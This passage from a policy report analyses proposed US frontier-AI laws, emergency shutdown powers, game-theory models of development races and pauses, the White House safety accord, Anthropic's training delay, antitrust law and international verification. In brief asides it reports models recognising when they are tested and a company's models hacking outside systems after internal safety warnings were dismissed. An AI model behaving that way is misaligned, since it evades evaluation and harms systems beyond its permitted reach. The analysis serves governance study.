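Two more proposals came out in the week of Trahan's revision. California published recommendations on 18 November that include baseline standards set by the state. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act the next day (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the California and federal proposals of that week would allow emergency shutdowns without defining what triggers them, and asks whether anyone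 has ever tested the shutdown procedure. California's plan makes preemption more important, because a federal law that froze state rules could block state standards stricter than the federal ones.

### Whether the danger must be imminent

An official who can act only in an emergency may act too late. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights on Monday, an order on Thursday cannot retrieve them. Stolen weights and a released virus are equally hard to recover.

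The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk broadly, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm. Read literally, this covers a present risk even if the harm is far off. On this reading, the secretary could suspend a model before its release if it can help a novice make a biological weapon, even if nobody has yet tried to use it that way.

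But a developer's lawyers would reply that Congress must have meant something by "imminent", and that the literal reading would turn an emergency power into a general licensing power. Because nobody can know which view a court would take, a cautious secretary might wait for stronger evidence than the text requires. Congress could settle this by listing test results sufficient for an order, such as a novice completing the hardest steps of making a pathogen with a model's help.

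*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories define hazard levels for AI, as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities and health officials do for laboratories that handle pathogens. Each level would have its own compulsory safeguards, and the agencies would publish the levels within six months and test them against real incidents. Developers would then know in advance which safeguards a dangerous result would require. AI hazards are harder to measure than the amount of radioactive material in a building, though, because evaluators' measurements are less reliable and models sometimes recognise a test.

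Nicholas Garcia of the consumer group Public Knowledge supports the FRONTIER Act as the best proposal so far. He wants binding rules during development, before deployment and after a model is in wide use, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Emergency orders can in principle apply at all three stages. An order during development would avoid having to recall a released model, but the government would have to learn of the danger before the model was finished.

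### Too few people to do the testing

The bill allows for a possible shortage of qualified assessors. The undersecretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and top-tier developers have a year to hire an assessor once the undersecretary has licensed one with room for a client. Compulsory assessments might therefore begin about a year and a half after the law passed, or later. The secretary could issue emergency orders from the start, but for much of that time there would be no licensed assessor to recommend them.

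METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that few outside assessors are available. An assessor that works at several companies can compare their methods, but it can also make the same mistake at all of them.

Supporters can reply that only the handful of companies with both $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed assessor. Assessors could subcontract specialist work, for instance to a laboratory that knows about pathogens. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether there were enough assessors. Prior approval would need far more staff, because each model would have to wait for review. Exempting minor updates would shorten the queue, but someone would have to decide which updates were minor.

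### Influence over the assessors and the secretary

The companies that these laws would regulate are helping to write them. OpenAI published its blueprint in June, and Anthropic published a draft bill in October. They know more than legislators about how models work, so their advice is useful, but they also benefit from rules that are easy to meet.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose its own assessor from the licensed ones. An assessor that wanted to keep a rich client might avoid an alarming conclusion. To guard against this, the bill requires assessors to show that they are independent of the industry, and they can lose their licence if models they have verified turn out to lack adequate protection. The undersecretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, including one that tries to reproduce earlier findings. These powers would have little effect if the undersecretary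 had no staff to use them.

The bill also protects assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without this protection, a small nonprofit might refuse to assess a model that could cause billions in damage. But it also means that the main deterrent to careless assessment has to be the threat of losing a licence, instead of the liability that deters carelessness elsewhere.

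Industry can also influence the secretary, a political appointee who makes the final decision even if the undersecretary disagrees. The technology executives who reportedly lobbied the president over the June order on AI testing could make similar calls about an emergency order. The bill requires the secretary to notify Congress of every order, but not of referrals that don't lead to one. State attorneys general who signed up to receive referrals would probably learn of these. They could not issue an order themselves, but their knowledge of the warning would make it harder for the secretary to suppress.

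### New firms, foreign firms and released weights

Licensing tends to favour established companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand long delays. S. 2938 has this problem because its testing duty depends on computing power, regardless of a company's income. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids it, because a start-up that trained a frontier model would have to publish a report and disclose incidents but would not have to pay for a licensed assessor.

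This generosity means that a company with $4 billion in revenue over three years could build a model as dangerous as a larger rival's without a licensed assessor there to warn the secretary. The company would still have a yearly audit, but only to check whether it had followed its own framework. Basing the strictest duties on a model's tested abilities would cover this company, but it would also place a heavy burden on the next small firm to reach the frontier.

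U.S. rules are harder to enforce against foreign developers. The FRONTIER Act covers companies operating in interstate or foreign commerce, so it probably applies to a Chinese company that sells access to Americans. The U.S. government could try to cut off that company's American business, but it could not easily collect a fine in China or stop the company from publishing its model weights online.

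An emergency order under the bill cannot stop everyone from using a model whose weights are already public. The order covers modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it does not apply to an unrelated person who has already downloaded the weights.

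The power to stop a deployment is more useful before a model's weights are published. The bill treats a release of weights as a substantial modification, even if the developer already offers the model as a hosted service. The developer must then publish a new report, and the undersecretary can demand another assessment. An American developer would therefore face further scrutiny before a release that it can't reverse. But if a foreign rival soon published an equally capable model, an order blocking the release would only have delayed the availability of such a model.

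### When the government is the danger

An official who can stop a deployment also holds power over the companies. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how the government might use that power. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger government systems.

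Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

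The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A military that depends on a supplier has good reason to worry that the supplier could change or disable the product. But the same ability lets a developer repair or withdraw a faulty model. A government that penalises companies for keeping this control would push them towards models that nobody can withdraw.

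Anthropic has continued to release models since the designation, which did not ban deployment. But the designation shows that the government may call something a security measure while it is in a dispute with the company over other matters. The power to suspend models would let officials threaten a company's whole business. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic would lose about $8 billion if an order covered all its models for 45 days.

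In an unusual safeguard, the FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. The clause addresses a problem that arose in June 2026, when the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5. LawAI wrote the following week that the incident showed the need for a transparent, lawful and democratically legitimate way to handle such dangers.

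However, the clause probably would not have prevented the supply-chain designation. The Pentagon acted because it distrusted a supplier, and it did not argue that Claude was about to cause a catastrophe. An official who wanted to punish a company could cite similar grounds to avoid the bill's procedure.

A secretary could also abuse provisional orders, because no court could review one on ordinary grounds until the secretary had issued a final order. A secretary could suspend a critic's newest model for 45 days, then let the order lapse without ever having to defend it before a judge. The bill allows constitutional challenges to the emergency power itself, but a claim that one order was retaliation might not qualify. The secretary could not repeat the order without materially different facts, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. But because a lead in this market can last only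 two weeks, one order might be enough to help a favoured rival.

Congress could close much of this gap by letting a judge review a provisional order within a few days while the order stayed in force. It could also give the decision to a panel whose members the president could not easily dismiss. A panel would be less vulnerable to one person's errors than a single secretary, and harder for a company to win over. But it would be slower, which is a disadvantage if a model is already helping someone attack a power grid.

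Companies would still face government pressure if all these bills were rejected. Officials restricted Fable 5, opposed wider access to Claude Mythos Preview and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, all without a law written for frontier models. A statute would give officials a stronger power, but it would also make them write down their reasons, meet deadlines and eventually defend their decisions in court. Someone who distrusts the government can therefore support a narrow emergency law if it replaces the informal methods, though the FRONTIER Act would replace only some of them.

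## Agreements to hold back

Companies that would slow down if their rivals did too may be able to agree to this without a regulator. Each can promise to hold back as long as the others do, and return to full speed if someone cheats. Governments can make the same bargain. Whether such an agreement lasts depends on how much each side fears a disaster and how soon it would notice cheating.

### When two rivals can hold back

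In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. Safety, meaning alignment research or society's preparedness, advances at a steady rate g, slower than racing. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds the safety level. It would end both firms' profits for good, and the risk can rise as the gap widens. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

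Suppose both firms are exactly at the safety level. They can "pace", which means advancing at speed g and staying safe, or they can race. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. If the rival will race whatever happens, a firm that slows down gives up more, (1 − g)α, because it loses its own growth and the rival does not slow down in return. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with λ, the rate of disaster that racing brings, averaged in a way that allows for rising risk:

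- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable. Each firm would gain by breaking a promise to pace.
- If λ is between the two amounts, both pacing and racing are stable. Each firm would rather that both paced, but it will race if it expects the other to.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not, because a firm with a lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

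One of their numerical examples has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. With λ at 0.9, the example falls in the middle case. The leader starts at the safety level with a small lead, and its future profits, measured against its current rate of profit, are worth:

| The leader's choice | The rival's response | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Race at once | Keeps racing | 0.345 |
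| Slow down until the rival catches up | Keeps racing | 0.340 |
| Slow down until the rival catches up | Then paces too | 0.370 |

The first two values are Fudenberg and Koh's, and the third follows from their formulas. A firm benefits from slowing down only if its rival responds by slowing down too. The firms can sustain this restraint with a threat that both will race forever if either one stops holding back. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that has started to race, even though it exposes both firms to disaster.

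In *Strategic Preemption*, the prospect of a worse disaster did not deter two rivals, because each expected the other to deploy anyway. Here the firms can observe and respond to each other's actions, so greater danger favours restraint, as do faster safety progress and more patient owners. But if capability is already far above the safety level, the firms lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they keep racing. An agreement is therefore easier to keep if the firms make it early.

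### Hidden progress and holdouts

A company can use a model internally for months before anyone outside knows what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh include this delay in their model by letting each firm see its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races can then build a lead while its rival is still pacing, and the punishment comes later. In the middle case, if the risk of disaster never exceeds (1 − g)α, the firms can keep pacing only when the lag is at or below some maximum.

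That maximum can be short. If the risk jumps to a constant rate as soon as capability passes the safety level, and the other values stay as in the example, pacing can withstand a lag of up to 0.61 units of time at a rate of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a rate of 0.6. If a unit were a year, those lags would be about seven months and one month. The values are illustrative and the discount rate is implausibly high, but the example shows that even a short period of secrecy can undermine an agreement when the danger is only moderate.

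This result seems to contradict *Racing to the precipice*, in which teams that knew more about one another took more risks, but those teams chose their precautions once and could not respond to a rival's later actions. Openness about capabilities can therefore encourage restraint if rivals will keep watching each other, but haste if they expect a single decisive contest.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends on whichever firm is furthest ahead, so a holdout, an actor that refuses to join the agreement, brings the danger back once it passes the safety level, however careful the others are. How long this takes depends on how far below that level it starts. If the holdout is six months of full-speed work below it and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, the holdout needs a year to catch up, because the safety level keeps rising. The others' restraint helps during that year,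 and for longer if the holdout had been learning from their releases.

Both firms in the model can see where the safety level is, but real companies would have to agree on it, and no test yet measures it for AI developers. An optimistic company might believe it was pacing while its rival believed the company was cheating. However, the model's firms care only about profit, and companies that also cared about the public's losses would find restraint easier.

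### The White House accord

The most prominent agreement among developers so far does not mention speed. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

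1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

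The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The accord leaves open whether Congress should later turn these steps into law.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Gan notes that it sets no penalties.

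Compliance depends mainly on people the company chooses. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and at Meta and SpaceXAI, one shareholder could replace the directors on that committee. The accord also provides for no inspector to assure each signatory that the others are complying, which is the assurance a bargain between rivals needs most.

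The second layer helps only if executives listen to the internal team. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success in itself. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*), but he did not say who would be on it.

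Moonshot, Z.ai and the other Chinese developers of open models did not sign the accord, nor did Mistral or Amazon. The accord can work without them because it asks only for audits, and each audit can make the audited company's own models safer. An accord that limited the speed of development would have had to deal with these holdouts.

### Anthropic's delay

A company can also hold back first and hope that others follow. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better security for its weights and better alignment before training a new generation. No incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely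 more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic continues its research during the delay, so the delayed run can start with better methods, and other companies keep working too.

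The waiting period does more because it slows the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei wants legislation to set it at 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland reports these median delays:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The 14-day figures are based on a wait that continues throughout the period of rapid AI progress. The longer wait would have to begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland considers a generous assumption. All the estimates are highly uncertain.

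Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay can use up much of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI while hardly changing when the world gets a dangerous model. The estimate of two to three days also leaves out the delay's main purpose. If Anthropic makes its weights much harder to steal in that time, the delay is worth more than a few days.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that one company's good practice can spread without a contract. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in it. OpenAI arranged embedded assessors a month after Anthropic announced its own, although by then the accord already called for outside evaluators at both companies. Slowing down is harder to spread this way because a delay directly helps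 any competitor that does not copy it, whereas hosting an assessor is only a small burden.

### Antitrust law

If the heads of the leading companies agreed privately to delay their next models, they might be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Violations can lead to prison sentences, and customers can sue for three times their losses. A company that decides on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did, makes no such agreement.

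A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In the 1970s an American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unreasonable. A court might treat an agreement to train weaker models the same way. It would probably be more lenient towards shared test standards or warnings about a newly discovered danger, which can improve products without limiting how many of them companies sell.

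The case for an exemption is that the law may forbid the most helpful kind of restraint, a common rule among companies. In Gan's model, such a rule achieves much more than one company's restraint. A company that fears lawsuits may refuse even to discuss one with rivals who would accept it.

The case against an exemption is that rivals have cooperated to protect themselves before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting guilt. AI companies with an exemption could similarly agree to postpone an expensive safeguard, or set a safety standard that only they could afford to meet. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that even government action to slow AI could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

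Congress could reduce this risk with a narrow antitrust exemption that covered only published agreements on waiting periods or safety thresholds. An official would have to approve each agreement, new firms could join on equal terms, and the exemption would expire unless Congress renewed it. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved, but a president's signature alone does not give them this protection.

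An antitrust exemption would let companies agree to wait, but it could not make a holdout join. A law that imposed the same waiting period on everyone would bind holdouts without any deal among the companies. Companies can lobby for such a law together, because antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government.

The restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model might not need an exemption either. Each firm watches the other and responds, and American antitrust law doesn't punish parallel behaviour without an agreement. But the firms must be able to see each other's capabilities, and exchanging that information privately could look like evidence of an agreement. It would be safer for both firms to get the information from an independent evaluator that published its findings.

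### Agreements between states

Even a strict American rule would leave Chinese developers free to continue. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated such principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

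The G20 is a sensible place to start because it includes both the United States and China, but its declarations are not legally binding and usually need every member's consent. Chatham House, a British think tank, lists the G20 among several bodies that have not made substantial progress on governing AI. It warns that consensus at the United Nations tends to produce the weakest terms everyone can accept, and the compact faces the same risk. A shared duty to report incidents would still be useful. It would have given Australia a clearer claim to early warning of the Medicare breach.

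A moratorium would go much further. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dispute the usual objection that each state gains by continuing, whatever the other does. In their model, two states either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make it safe. A state values winning safely at 1, and C is how bad it considers a loss of control on the same scale.

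A simplified example with illustrative numbers shows how C affects the choice to race. Two equally capable states compete, each either racing or holding back, and the loser gets nothing. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it has a 90% chance of winning. A catastrophe can happen only if a racing state wins, and if it happens, both states lose C.

| A state's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
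|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| Race | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If C is below about 2, each state races regardless of what the other does. Between about 2 and 22, each prefers to do the same as the other, whether that is pausing or racing. Above about 22, each pauses regardless. Roussel and colleagues call these three situations preemption, trust and safe harmony. They add a fourth, subversion, in which the leading state pauses but the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

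A smaller prize makes a pause easier. In the example, if the loser of a safe race still gets 0.3, perhaps because it shares in the new technology, mutual restraint becomes stable once C exceeds about 1.1. Roussel and colleagues also find that pre-emptive racing is most likely when the two states are close to equal. American export controls on chips could therefore give the United States enough of a lead to pause, or give China more reason to race.

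The model shows that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, but not that governments now see it that way. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for one currently appears limited. They cite researchers' warnings and polls as evidence that this room is growing, including a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Voters' fears may influence a government, but its own estimate of C could be much lower than theirs. Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition and commissioned some of the polling.

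Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He favours slowing down at home and negotiating with China. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country cannot be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would resume research only as fast as needed to keep the United States from falling behind. So they disagree largely about how long safety research will take.

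### What inspectors would have to see

In the trust situation, each state needs evidence that the other has stopped. Inspectors would first have to find the chips that could train a frontier model. This is easier because few companies make such chips and very large data centres are hard to hide. Smuggled chips and chips that a state makes itself are harder to count.

The inspectors must then find out what the chips are doing. A data centre that serves customers can also train a model, and the two uses can look alike from outside. A ban on all large training runs would be the easiest to check. A waiting period would be much harder, because the inspectors would need to know when a company finished a model and how its researchers used it afterwards.

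Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for now. China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. A workable system would therefore have to reveal how much computing a data centre does without revealing the model. Under arms-control treaties, inspectors have similarly counted missiles and warheads without learning how the warheads worked.

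Inspectors would also have to watch smaller data centres as training became cheaper. A limit that covers every dangerous training run this year could miss some next year unless the parties keep lowering it.

Chatham House expects a lasting system to emerge only after a crisis, once inaction is clearly worse than cooperating. The United States and China have taken a smaller step without waiting for a crisis. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Governments could not use a hotline to verify a pause, but each could use it to quickly ask whether the other had lost control of a system or was attacking on purpose.
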